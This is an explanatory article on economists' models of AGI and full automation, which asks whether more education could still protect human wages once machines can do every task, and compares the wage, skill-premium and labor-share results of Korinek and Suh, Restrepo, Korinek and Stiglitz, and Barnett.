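# Economists' models of AGI and whether education can preserve human wages

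## How education raises wages, and what full automation would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task human workers can do. Several economists have built mathematical models of an economy with AGI, mainly to work out how it would affect output, wages and the division of income. For about a century, more schooling has been the standard remedy for workers threatened by machines. As machines took over simple work, people trained for harder work, and on the whole the training paid off. Economists can also use these models to ask whether more schooling would still help if machines could do the harder work too.

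In models of full automation, education mostly cannot preserve human wages. Once a machine can do anything a person could train for, an employer has no reason to pay a trained worker more than the machine would cost. Some skills would still earn more than others because they take more computing power to copy, and in one prominent model overall wages end up higher than before AGI. But wages have kept up with economic growth because growth required human skill that could not be manufactured, and schooling cannot restore that scarcity once machines have the same skills. The main exception is work that people choose to reserve for humans.

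### Why educated workers earn more

In a competitive market, wages tend toward the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more unit of work. Suppose one more baker adds $200 a day to a bakery's income after the cost of flour and fuel. If the wage is $150, the bakery and its competitors gain by hiring, so they bid the wage up. If the wage is $250, the bakery loses $50 a day on the last baker, so it employs fewer. The wage therefore settles near $200. Unions, minimum wages and employers with few rivals can move pay away from this level.

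How much an extra worker adds to output, known as the marginal product of labor, depends on how scarce workers are and what they have to work with. Korinek (2024) explains the long history of wages this way in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input, and populations grew until an extra worker produced just enough to live on. Afterward, people could accumulate machines and buildings much faster than the workforce grew, so labor became the scarce input. Its marginal product rose as output in the advanced countries grew roughly 20-fold.

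Education raises a worker's marginal product by adding to human capital, the skills and knowledge that make a person more productive. It can do so by making someone faster at the same task. A typist who learns to type twice as many pages is worth two untrained typists, and earns about twice as much. Education can also open up tasks that the worker could not do at all before. A nurse who retrains as a surgeon does not do the old job faster; she does operations. (Some of a graduate's higher pay may have nothing to do with either, if employers simply treat the degree as proof of ability the student already had.)

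Acemoglu and Autor (2012), in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, argue that the usual theory treats human capital as extra units of labor and pays too little attention to which tasks a skill makes possible. They compared US states between 1960 and 2007. In a typical state, one more year of average schooling was associated with about 9 percent more growth in income per person over two decades. Where the share of professional, managerial and technical jobs started five percentage points higher, the gain was nearly twice as large. They call this evidence preliminary, and a few unusual states affect part of it, but it fits the idea that schooling raises incomes most where there is plenty of difficult work for educated people.

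### The race between education and technology

In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the pay of educated workers as the outcome of a race between education and technology. New technology raises the demand for skilled workers, and schools and universities raise the supply. When demand grows faster, the skill premium rises, meaning the amount by which a skilled worker out-earns an unskilled one. When supply grows faster, the premium falls. Economists usually write the race like this:

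ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S/U)]

Here w_S and w_U are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, S and U are the quantities of each kind of labor, and D is the relative demand for skill. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for the other. The easier this is, the less a change in supply changes the premium.

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, applied this framework to US survey data on about 1.4 million workers. Over those years, the supply of college-educated labor relative to high-school-educated labor grew by about 4.5 percent a year. With their estimate of σ, about 1.4, that growth alone would have cut college wages relative to high school wages by about 3 percent a year, enough to halve the ratio over the period. Instead, the college premium fluctuated around an almost flat trend and ended higher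 than it began, so demand for graduates must also have grown by about 4.5 percent a year.

The swings in the college wage premium are the more persuasive evidence. During most of the 1970s the supply of graduates grew faster than average, and among young workers the ratio of college to high school wages fell from 1.61 in 1969 to 1.44 in 1979. Then supply growth slowed, demand grew faster than supply, and the ratio reached 1.82 by 1987. Katz and Murphy inferred demand from wages and quantities of labor, and a smooth upward trend in demand combined with fluctuations in supply fits the record fairly well.

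In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) extended the estimates to cover 1914 to 2017. Average schooling rose by 0.79 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but only 0.29 years per decade for those born later. They estimate that slower growth in the supply of graduates explains 62 percent of the college wage premium's shift from slow decline before 1979 to rapid growth afterward. The policy lesson seemed to be that sending more people to college would raise their pay and narrow the gap for everyone else. But between 1992 and 2008 the premium rose by only about half as much as Katz and Murphy's equation predicts, and most of the recent growth in wage inequality has occurred within education groups, especially among college graduates.

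A more serious problem is that the formula treats technology only as something that makes workers more productive, never as something that replaces them. As Acemoglu and Autor point out, this means that any technical improvement raises the wages of both skilled and unskilled workers. American data already contradict this. Between 1979 and 1992, real earnings fell about 11 percent for men who had only finished high school and about 18 percent for men who had not finished it. Acemoglu and Autor instead model tasks separately from skills. In their model, machines take over particular tasks, and the people who used to do them move to other tasks, sometimes at lower pay.

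On this view, schooling protects people by moving them to work that machines cannot do. The advice to study more therefore works only if such work exists, people can learn it, and machines remain unable to do it throughout a student's career. These conditions held in the twentieth century, so nobody needed to state them.

### What changes when no tasks are left

Past automation took over some tasks and left others, which often became more valuable. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each, and machines can do nine of them at trivial cost. The worker can now finish ten jobs in the time one used to take, and may earn far more than before if customers want the extra output. Once a machine can also do the tenth step, an extra worker adds only what an extra machine would add. Each of the first nine rounds of automation may have raised wages, so two centuries of machinery and rising pay are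 a poor guide to what happens when the last step is automated.

Korinek puts the same contrast in two equations. In the industrial age, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where A is the level of technology, K is capital (produced equipment, including computers and robots) and L is labor. Investment adds to K, but nobody can quickly add to L, so labor becomes more valuable as capital accumulates. With AGI and capable robots, the equation becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is machines doing human work. Because M is added to L, a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. Investment can also increase M without limit.

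Economists define AGI in slightly different ways. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines it as AI that can perform all tasks humans can perform. Korinek's own essay applies the term to cognitive work and assumes that robots able to do any physical work will follow soon after. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) requires only that compute, the computing resources needed to run AI systems, could in principle do all economically valuable work, even where that would cost too much to be worthwhile. Below, full automation means that machines can do all physical and mental work, including any new work that appears. Including new work matters because new occupations have so far made up for lost ones. If machines can do the new jobs from the first day, displaced workers will have no jobs to retrain for.

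Schooling still has a role as long as automation is incomplete. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models partial automation. In this model, when AI-assisted tasks can easily substitute for other kinds of work, the return to education falls for cognitive skills that can be written down as rules and rises for skills such as organizational leadership, complex judgment and physical dexterity. Students can respond by choosing a different course of study. But the gains come entirely from tasks that AI cannot do, and no such tasks would remain under full automation.

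### The argument in three claims

The leading models contain no schools. Korinek and Suh's basic version has a single household with a fixed amount of labor, and Restrepo takes the number of people with each skill as given. What they imply about education is an inference, and it rests on three claims:

1. No skill a person can learn is out of machines' reach.
2. A skill is then worth no more than the machine that replaces it.
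3. That worth does not keep growing with the economy.

The claim about how much work machines will be able to do is an assumption that the models cannot prove. Restrepo states it as a premise. Korinek and Suh treat it as one of two possibilities. In the first, human tasks have a maximum complexity, which machines eventually surpass. In the second, there is no maximum, and wages may rise forever if enough hard tasks remain. The old advice to get more education would then still hold, at least for people able to learn those tasks.

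Competition prevents a skill from being worth more than the cost of a machine that can do the same work. If software can do an accountant's work for $30 a day, a firm that pays a person $200 for it will lose business to firms that use the software. This assumes that buyers do not care whether a person or a machine did the work, which is true of most bookkeeping but probably not of the work done at most weddings.

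Economists disagree most about how fast the cap on wages would rise. If it rose as fast as the economy, workers would share in the growth, though not because of their schooling. Whether it does depends on how cheap machines become and what else stays scarce. In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive but fall further behind output as the economy grows, while in Korinek and Suh's they collapse at full automation.

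### Wage level, skill premium and labor share

People often confuse three quantities when they argue about AI and pay. The wage level is what workers earn, adjusted for prices. The skill premium is the extra pay that skilled workers earn over less skilled ones. The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers.

Wages, the skill premium and the labor share can move in opposite directions. Suppose an economy with two workers produces 100 units a year. The skilled worker earns 40, the unskilled worker earns 20, and the owners of capital get the other 40. Years later, output is 1,000 and each worker earns 60. Both wages have risen, the skill premium has vanished, and the labor share has fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent. Someone could cite the higher wages as a triumph for workers, the lost skill premium as the end of any financial reason to study, or the lower labor share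 as a takeover by capital.

Real data show similar splits. Katz and Murphy found that from 1979 to 1987, real weekly wages rose by about 8 percent for US college graduates and fell by about 4 percent for high school graduates. So part of the growth in the college premium came from falling wages for high school graduates. In theory, the split can be much wider. Restrepo finds that the labor share goes to zero under AGI while total wages exceed their earlier level, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites a 2022 model by Ray and Mookherjee in which the labor share can fall to zero while real wages rise without limit.

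Whether education can preserve wages is a question about the wage level. Tinbergen's race is about the wage premium for education, so evidence from it does not automatically apply to the wage level. The wage level also differs from the standard of living, since people get income from investments, rents and government transfers as well.

### Who built the models

Most of this work comes from a small group, and several of its members have ties to the AI industry. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, joined an economic advisory council in 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). He now leads Anthropic's research on transformative AI while remaining a professor (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). His two 2024 papers predate both roles,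 but the Anthropic Institute published a newer one, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the partial automation of cognitive work up to 2030. Donghyun Suh was also at the University of Virginia when he and Korinek wrote their paper. Korinek wrote his earlier work on AI and inequality with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz.

Pascual Restrepo, of Yale University, discloses on the first page of his paper that he has sat on Anthropic's advisory council since May 2025. Matthew Barnett wrote about wages after AGI for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and later co-wrote an essay for the automation company Mechanize. That essay, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), predicts that full automation will make wages collapse and most people much richer, and says the company aims to bring this about as soon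 as possible.

These ties do not affect whether a proof is correct, and anyone with the training can check the derivations. They are more of a concern for the models' starting assumption that machines will be able to do everything, because AI companies raise money on that expectation.

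## What a skill is worth once machines can do the same work

Competition would cap an accountant's pay at the cost of software that does the same work. It is less clear whether a surgeon could still earn more than the accountant once machines can do surgery too. Korinek and Suh reach a different answer from Restrepo, mainly because they make different assumptions about the cost of running a machine on a hard task.

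### When labor is scarce

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, best read as the compute a machine needs to do the task. At any time, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. This automation frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has done for decades. The share of tasks below it is Φ (phi). (The authors appear not to have revised the paper since March 2024, the date on Korinek's faculty page, Darden School of Business' *Anton Korinek*.)

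Below the frontier, one unit of capital does exactly as much as one unit of labor. Above it, capital is useless. Workers therefore concentrate on the tasks above the frontier for as long as those tasks pay better, which is the case when

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

The left side of the inequality is capital per worker, and the right side is the number of machine tasks per human task. Suppose there is twice as much capital as labor, but only 1.5 machine tasks for every human task. Each machine task then has more capital than each human task has labor, so an extra worker adds more to output than an extra machine and earns more. When the inequality fails, some workers have to take tasks that machines can also do. A worker and a machine then each earn A, the output of one unit of either.

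A small example shows how the wage moves. Let K, L and A all equal 1, and let the elasticity of substitution between tasks be 0.5, so that extra work on one task makes up only partly for too little work on another. Output is then 1/(Φ² + (1 − Φ)²), and the model gives these values:

| Share of tasks machines can do (Φ) | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
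| 0.3 | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first automation helps workers, because idle capital is put to use and people can concentrate on fewer tasks. But the same number of people are also crowded into a shrinking set of tasks, and past Φ ≈ 0.29 this outweighs the gains. Wages can go from rising to falling abruptly. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labor and tasks that are much harder to substitute for one another, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Once machines can do around 83 percent, wages start to fall, and they drop by about 85 percent.

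More saving can delay the fall in wages. With ten units of capital instead of one, the wage at Φ = 0.5 in the table would be about 3.3. But the capital per worker needed to keep labor scarce is 9 when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, 99 when they can do 99 percent, and infinite when they can do everything. At Φ = 1, output is A × (K + L). An extra worker then adds A to output, the same as an extra machine, however many machines there already are, so no savings rate can raise wages at full automation.

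### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios from the same starting point, in which workers receive 66 percent of income and machines can already do about 61 percent of tasks. Their parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.40 and a floor of 0.5, so a fall to the floor would cut pay by almost two-thirds.

In the business-as-usual scenario, tasks have no maximum complexity, and the share that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise roughly in step. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation arrives, while economic growth rises to 18 percent a year. If AGI takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. Both timelines follow predictions by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In the last scenario, machines quickly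 take over many tasks, but a long tail of tasks is not automated, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse here too, but recover from about year 9 as capital accumulates and labor becomes scarce again.

Korinek describes this as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and the accumulation of capital that complements the remaining human tasks, which raises them. With the parameters used in the simulations, if the human share of tasks shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, capital can't keep up and wages fall to their floor, even with an endless supply of hard tasks.

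The dates in these simulations are inputs, so they aren't evidence of when AGI will arrive. Korinek's JVI lecture slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), list business as usual among the scenarios he considers more than 10 percent likely. The wage floor stays at 0.5 only because the simulations hold A constant. Automated research could raise the floor, and a shortage of land or minerals could lower wages further.

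### Workers with different skills

All workers in the simulations are identical, but in a short extension Korinek and Suh give each worker a skill level, the complexity of the hardest task that worker can do. Workers above the frontier all earn the same high wage, because Korinek and Suh assume that enough of them can do any of the remaining tasks. Workers below the frontier earn what a machine earns. Korinek and Suh write this wage as A, but in their baseline equations a machine earns less than A while labor is still scarce (0.27 in the table at Φ = 0.3). Workers whom machines overtake early might therefore earn less than the eventual wage floor for a while.

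This makes the skill premium all or nothing. A worker barely ahead of the machines earns as much as the most skilled worker, who only keeps the premium for longer. In another version sketched in the paper, workers differ in human capital, so some get more done in a day than others. When the frontier passes a worker's skill level, that human capital is "fully devalued", and workers who had more of it lose more.

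Long-run wages depend on whether human skill has a ceiling. If it does, machines eventually surpass even the most skilled workers, and labor is no longer scarce, as in the AGI scenarios. If skill can keep rising, the income of a shrinking elite may grow without limit, while nearly everyone else ends up earning only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

People in this model cannot raise their skill by studying, but the effect of letting them do so is fairly easy to infer. Suppose, for illustration, that the complexity of the tasks machines can do doubles every year. A student who spends four years learning to do tasks twice as complex delays the day machines catch up with her by one year. To be as far ahead of them at graduation as she was at enrollment, she would have to learn to do tasks 16 times as complex. Schooling could still pay very well for someone who reached the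 elite, if there is one.

*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) includes an education stage in a model of AI. Students can acquire two skills, and AI makes one of them easier to teach while also lowering its wage. Schools therefore risk getting better at teaching the skill that is losing value. But by assumption, more AI never lowers the wage of the other skill, so students always have a safe subject to switch to, which they would not have under full automation.

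### Restrepo's price for a skill

Restrepo assumes that some amount of compute, possibly a huge amount, can do what one worker does in each kind of work. The model also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning that output can't expand forever unless the amount of this work also expands or its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy keeps growing, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

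As compute grows, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. If firms left a bottleneck to a fixed number of workers, the price of that work would rise until compute could do it more cheaply. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, under which two countries gain by specializing even if one is better at everything. By that logic, AI could make bread and people could make wine. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his paper, Restrepo replies that the supply of bread would then keep growing with compute while the supply of wine stayed fixed, and that machines would make wine too because nobody wants endless bread and no wine.

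Once machines do all the bottleneck work, firms can shift compute between uses until one more unit adds the same amount of output everywhere. Restrepo calls that amount A, and it plays much the same role as Korinek and Suh's A. Now suppose a person takes over a job that was using five units of compute. Those five units can do something else and add 5A to output. The worker is therefore worth 5A to an employer, and competition pushes the wage to that level. People choose the most compute-hungry work their skill allows, because it pays best. The compute needed to replace them in that work is the skill's compute-equivalent units (CEU), so

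wage = A × CEU

Suppose A, the output that one unit of compute adds, is $10 a day. A worker retrains from a skill that takes 2 units of compute to replace to one that takes 5, and her pay rises from $20 to $50 a day. If the economy's stock of compute then grows a hundredfold, output grows enormously, but she still earns $50 because replacing her still takes 5 units and each unit still adds $10. Education can move her to a better-paid skill, but it can't make the pay for that skill grow with the economy.

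The formula doesn't include the number of people who have the skill. If a million others retrained the same way, the wage would stay at $50, because they would add little to the vast supply of machines doing the same work. In Tinbergen's race, by contrast, a large increase in graduates lowers the college premium.

Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because compute has more valuable uses elsewhere. This work pays less than A × CEU, since firms would automate it at any higher wage. The slides describe this as "stable employment but no growing wages". *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported it as a forecast that most human work will escape automation, but Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

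How quickly a skill falls to its long-run price depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, machines first take over the tasks that need the least of it, workers move gradually to other tasks, and pay doesn't drop suddenly for any skill. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can displace workers overnight. Once machines can do every task a skill is used for, workers with that skill have no other tasks to move to, and their pay drops at once to A × CEU. Until then they may have earned far more, because no machine could do the work. In this second case, a student choosing a specialty would have to guess the order in which breakthroughs will arrive.

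### Higher wages than when?

Restrepo uses a simple thought experiment to prove that total wages don't fall below their pre-AGI level. A small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they produce things the old way and earn their old wages. If they produced more there than they had been adding outside, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been earning at least their old wages outside. The argument fails if land or another input is also scarce, because the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

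The labor share still shrinks toward zero, because compute keeps growing and the value of human work doesn't. A hundred workers with skills worth 5 units each count as 500 units of compute. They receive a third of all income when the economy also has 1,000 units of actual compute, and about 0.5 percent when it has 100,000, though their wage is the same in both cases. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 10^28 for all of humanity, and that the economy's compute could eventually reach 10^54.

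The theorem compares wages after AGI with wages in a "pre-AGI economy" that has no compute at all, so it doesn't show that wages will end up higher than they are today. The choice of starting point makes a large difference in Korinek and Suh's model. In the table above, the wage is 1 with no automation and 1 with full automation, so workers lose nothing on Restrepo's comparison, but they lose almost a third if the starting point is Φ = 0.3. In the simulations, the wage collapses from 1.40 to 0.5, which is also what it would be with no automation at all. The two papers' headline results seem opposed partly because they are based on different starting points.

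Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also raise this objection in *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's paper. They think it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers, and they cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. In Restrepo's own results, total wages can fall during the transition if breakthroughs are the constraint, though they rise throughout if compute is.

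Thompson and colleagues also question several of the model's assumptions. Rare minerals and other scarce inputs may limit growth, however capable AI becomes. People buy different things as they get richer, which a model with constant returns to scale can't capture. And if the owners of AI gain overwhelming political power, workers may not receive even their marginal product. They question the definition of AGI too, because they doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, whom people pay to watch struggle. But they think this objection barely weakens the argument, because output could grow without limit even if machines did only some of the work.

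Their most practical objection is that Restrepo assumes the supply of compute will keep growing. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although graphics chips have kept improving for longer. If compute became expensive to expand, its growth might even stop, and firms would keep hiring people for work that machines could technically do. The discussants cite an analysis of computer vision which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades in tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Such a delay would matter a great deal to someone choosing a degree now, because a four-year course can pay off over 30 years even if its value later collapses.

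### Would a harder skill still pay more?

The two models disagree about the skill premium. In Korinek and Suh's model, a task's complexity determines when machines can do it, but not what it costs afterward. One unit of capital replaces one unit of labor in both bookkeeping and brain surgery. Once machines can do both jobs, accountants and surgeons earn the same, and a surgeon's extra years of training no longer raise wages. In Restrepo's model, a task that takes more compute keeps costing more. If replacing a surgeon takes 2.5 times as much compute as replacing an accountant, the surgeon earns 2.5 times as much permanently, although neither wage grows.

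Restrepo's assumption seems more realistic, since harder problems generally take more compute to solve. Korinek and Suh's single ranking of skills is also a strong simplification. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models workers with several abilities, and some of them earn more than it costs to rent a machine even though AI is better than they are at one of those abilities. Good coordinators, for example, move into teams of AI workers and make those teams more productive. But their wages also fall as AI improves along the path the paper plots.

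But a premium for work that takes a lot of compute is not necessarily a premium for education. Long division takes years of school to learn but almost no compute, while lifting a patient safely out of bed may take a great deal of compute, and many people can learn to do it without a degree. Under Restrepo's formula, a graduate and a dropout would earn the same if the most compute-intensive work were something almost anyone could do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly ties pay to how hard a task is to automate, which in that model means how hard its results are to measure, and treats the level of skill as secondary. Even that premium might not last, because a better way of measuring the work could bring pay down toward the cost of compute.

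## Whether wages rise or fall after full automation

In Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, replaceable workers' wages eventually stay flat while the economy grows. Better technology could instead raise wages enormously, and a shortage of land or other resources could push them too low to live on. Either change could be far larger than what a few years of schooling add to a person's pay.

### Machines as extra workers

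*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) uses the equation Y = F(K, H + M), where Y is output, H is human labor, M is machine labor and K is all other capital. This is the equation from Korinek's later essay without the technology term. Doubling both K and H + M doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

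Suppose 100 people earn $100 a day each, and every 1 percent increase in labor lowers the wage by a third of a percent. A company then installs one machine that does as much work as one person. Output rises by about $100 a day, which goes to the machine's owner. The wage falls by about 33 cents a day, so the 100 workers lose $33 in total. The owners of other capital gain the same $33, because more labor now uses their buildings and tools.

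Korinek and Stiglitz prove that this loss and this gain always cancel out. With constant returns, payments to labor and capital add up to the whole of output:

(H + M)F_L + K·F_K = F

Here F_L is the wage and F_K is the return on capital. Adding a little machine labor raises the right side by F_L, the value of what the machine produces. The left side also rises by F_L, the machine's own earnings, so the other changes on that side must sum to zero:

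(H + M)F_LL + K·F_KL = 0

The first term is the fall in earnings for existing labor, and the second is the rise in earnings for capital.

In the long run, the higher return on capital attracts investment. In the simplest case, K grows in proportion to H + M, and the wage returns to its old level, although workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. But Korinek and Stiglitz cite research by Berg and colleagues which found that capital may take decades to catch up after a major labor-saving technology is introduced.

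Even in the long run, though, wages can end up higher or lower than they started, depending partly on the price of a robot. Suppose labor, human or robotic, receives two-thirds of income and equipment receives one-third, and each worker starts with $100,000 of equipment. Firms will buy robots and equipment until a dollar spent on either earns the same return, which happens when equipment per worker, human or robotic, is worth half as much as a robot. If a robot costs $200,000, workers keep their $100,000 of equipment and their old wage. If it costs $50,000, firms invest so much in robots that equipment per worker falls to $25,000, and the wage drops by 37 percent. If it costs $400,000, firms will buy more equipment first, and the wage will be 26 percent higher by the time robots are worth buying.

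Whether wages rise or fall after full automation depends on whether having more machines makes an extra person more useful or less. New equipment has raised wages for two centuries, but equipment such as the power loom needed people to run it. AI can be counted as labor, even though companies buy it like other equipment, because it could work without them. Even then, a small difference between human and machine work can change what happens to wages. For example, let output be Y = (√K + √L)², where K is machines and L is people. Machines can produce everything alone, because output is K when L is zero. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 100 units of machines and still one unit of people, output is 121 and the wage is 11, while the labor share has fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent. Wages rise in this example, even though machines can run the whole economy, because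 human work still adds something that machine work doesn't. AGI that could replace people perfectly would remove that difference.

Korinek and Stiglitz write little about education and treat retraining mainly as a way to help workers through the transition. They argue that during the Great Depression, farm workers displaced by better technology couldn't afford to move to cities and learn new trades until government spending in World War II helped them do both. They also argue that industrialists had a reason to support public schooling, since they needed skilled workers, but that the owners of sufficiently capable machines might have no such reason.

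### When land is scarce

More equipment cannot fully restore wages if production also needs a resource that investment cannot increase. Korinek and Stiglitz find that as machine labor grows, competition for land or another fixed factor drives up its price, real wages fall, and the owners of the scarce resource collect the gains. Workers can lose out even if production needs no land, because they need land for housing. If wealthy owners take the best places in a city, someone with the same paycheck as before may have to live farther out and commute longer.

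Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds a forecast on this idea. He writes output as

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

where L is labor including AGI, K is physical capital, W is land and A is productivity. The exponents add up to 1, so output doubles if all three inputs double. The wage is labor's marginal product:

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c

For illustration, let the exponents be 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. The amount of land never changes.

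| What increases | New output | New wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, 1,000-fold | 63 times the old level | 6% of the old level |
| Labor and capital, 1,000-fold | 501 times | 50% |
| Labor and capital, 1,000-fold, with doubled productivity | 1,002 times | 100% |

Suppose schooling had doubled each worker's output, and therefore her pay. A thousandfold increase in both labor and capital would cancel that gain, so a graduate would earn what an untrained worker used to earn. She would still earn twice as much as an untrained worker, so the skill premium would be unchanged. If only labor increased a thousandfold, she would have to become about 16 times as productive to keep her old wage.

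Barnett thinks AGI could multiply much faster than the equipment it needs. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge project. But he warns that this version of the argument could be misleading, because AGI would help build infrastructure and do research. He thinks faster innovation could plausibly keep wages up for many years, even after companies have widely adopted AGI.

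He doubts that innovation can keep wages up forever. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase about 10^129-fold, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physical limits should therefore slow progress eventually, and scarce land and energy would then start to lower wages.

Before the Industrial Revolution, if pay fell below what a family needed to survive, the population shrank, labor became scarcer and pay recovered. AGI systems need energy but no food, so their number could keep growing after human wages had fallen below subsistence. They might also make food more expensive by competing for the land used to grow it.

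Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These numbers don't come from his equations, which contain no dates. He believes technology is still far from its physical limits, so the argument based on those limits gives little reason to expect a collapse by 2045. The 20-year guess must rest mostly on AGI multiplying faster than physical capital, a problem he thinks innovation may well solve for a time. He calls the 1 in 3 chance somewhat low, and it takes into account laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer to hire people.

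The size of the fall also depends on how much land matters. If its exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital would lower wages by 29 percent instead of half. Natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, which seems to favor the lower number. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if other inputs can't easily replace land, its share of income grows as everything else becomes abundant. Inventors would then have more reason to find ways of using less land. In theory, all innovation would eventually serve that purpose, and growth would depend on how quickly it succeeded.

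### Automated research and fixed resources

Korinek and Suh examine both innovation and scarcity in extensions of their model. In one extension, machines gradually take over research as well as production. Research raises A, the general level of technology. Better technology increases output, which pays for more research equipment, which improves technology further. Growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a finite date, provided that

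Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and Φ is the share of production tasks. θ measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones, and it is negative if ideas become harder to find. If machines can do half of all research tasks and θ is 0, the explosion begins once they can also do more than half of production tasks. If θ is −2 instead, that threshold rises to about 83 percent.

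The wage in this model never falls below A, so it goes to infinity as A does. Wages could not become infinite in a real economy, but the result shows that they can recover from a collapse even when labor is no longer scarce. Schooling would contribute little to the recovery, since a rise in A raises the pay of trained and untrained workers in the same proportion.

The other extension adds a fixed factor, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income. Korinek and Suh put it into their business-as-usual scenario, in which machines never master every task and wages would otherwise rise forever. With the fixed factor, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years they are no higher than the return on machines.

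Wages fall when minerals are scarce because each additional machine adds less to output, so people eventually stop adding to the capital stock. Automation continues, but capital per worker can no longer rise enough to keep labor scarce. The long-run wage falls to the lowest return on a machine that covers its wear and still makes it worth keeping savings in. With the values from the main simulations, that return is 0.14, compared with a wage floor of 0.5 when there is no fixed factor such as minerals.

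This may be the paper's most discouraging result for education. Even if students spent their whole lives learning tasks that no machine can do, their wages would still collapse, because there would be too many people for the few tasks left. However, the extension assumes that all workers are identical. If only a few people could learn the hardest tasks, they might still earn more than a machine.

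Korinek and Suh think automated research will probably raise living standards quickly, and that fixed factors will probably limit both production and research eventually. This is close to Barnett's view that wages may hold up for years before they fall. But they don't combine automated research and fixed factors in one model, so their results don't show how high wages might rise before falling or how long they might stay high. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's large simulation model of automation, doesn't yet calculate wages, so it can't be used to estimate this either.

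### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect wages

Comparative advantage is a common reason for optimism about wages, because it implies that people would still have something to sell even if AGI were better at everything. Barnett accepts this but argues that comparative advantage doesn't limit how low wages can fall.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. To cook a meal, the machine gives up 10 reports and the person gives up one, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. If an hour of machine time costs $1, a machine-made meal costs one cent, so the person can earn at most one cent an hour by cooking. That is still ten times what she could earn by writing reports. If a cooking course doubled her speed, she could earn at most two cents an hour.

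According to the theory of comparative advantage, voluntary trade won't leave a worker worse off than producing everything for herself. But she needs land to grow her own food, and she may not be able to afford any if AGI has made it expensive. People also traded and specialized in the preindustrial economy that Korinek describes, and they earned barely enough to live on.

### Low wages and other income

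If wages fell below subsistence, people might still have enough other income to avoid hunger. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people can't keep working for less than it costs to stay alive and healthy unless someone else supports them. Without that support, the result would be unemployment rather than work at tiny wages.

There would be plenty of income to share. In the example with land, suppose output before AGI is 100, with workers receiving 60 and landowners 10. After labor and capital grow a thousandfold, the same workers receive 30 and the landowners about 5,000. A tax of 0.6 percent on income from land would replace all the lost wages.

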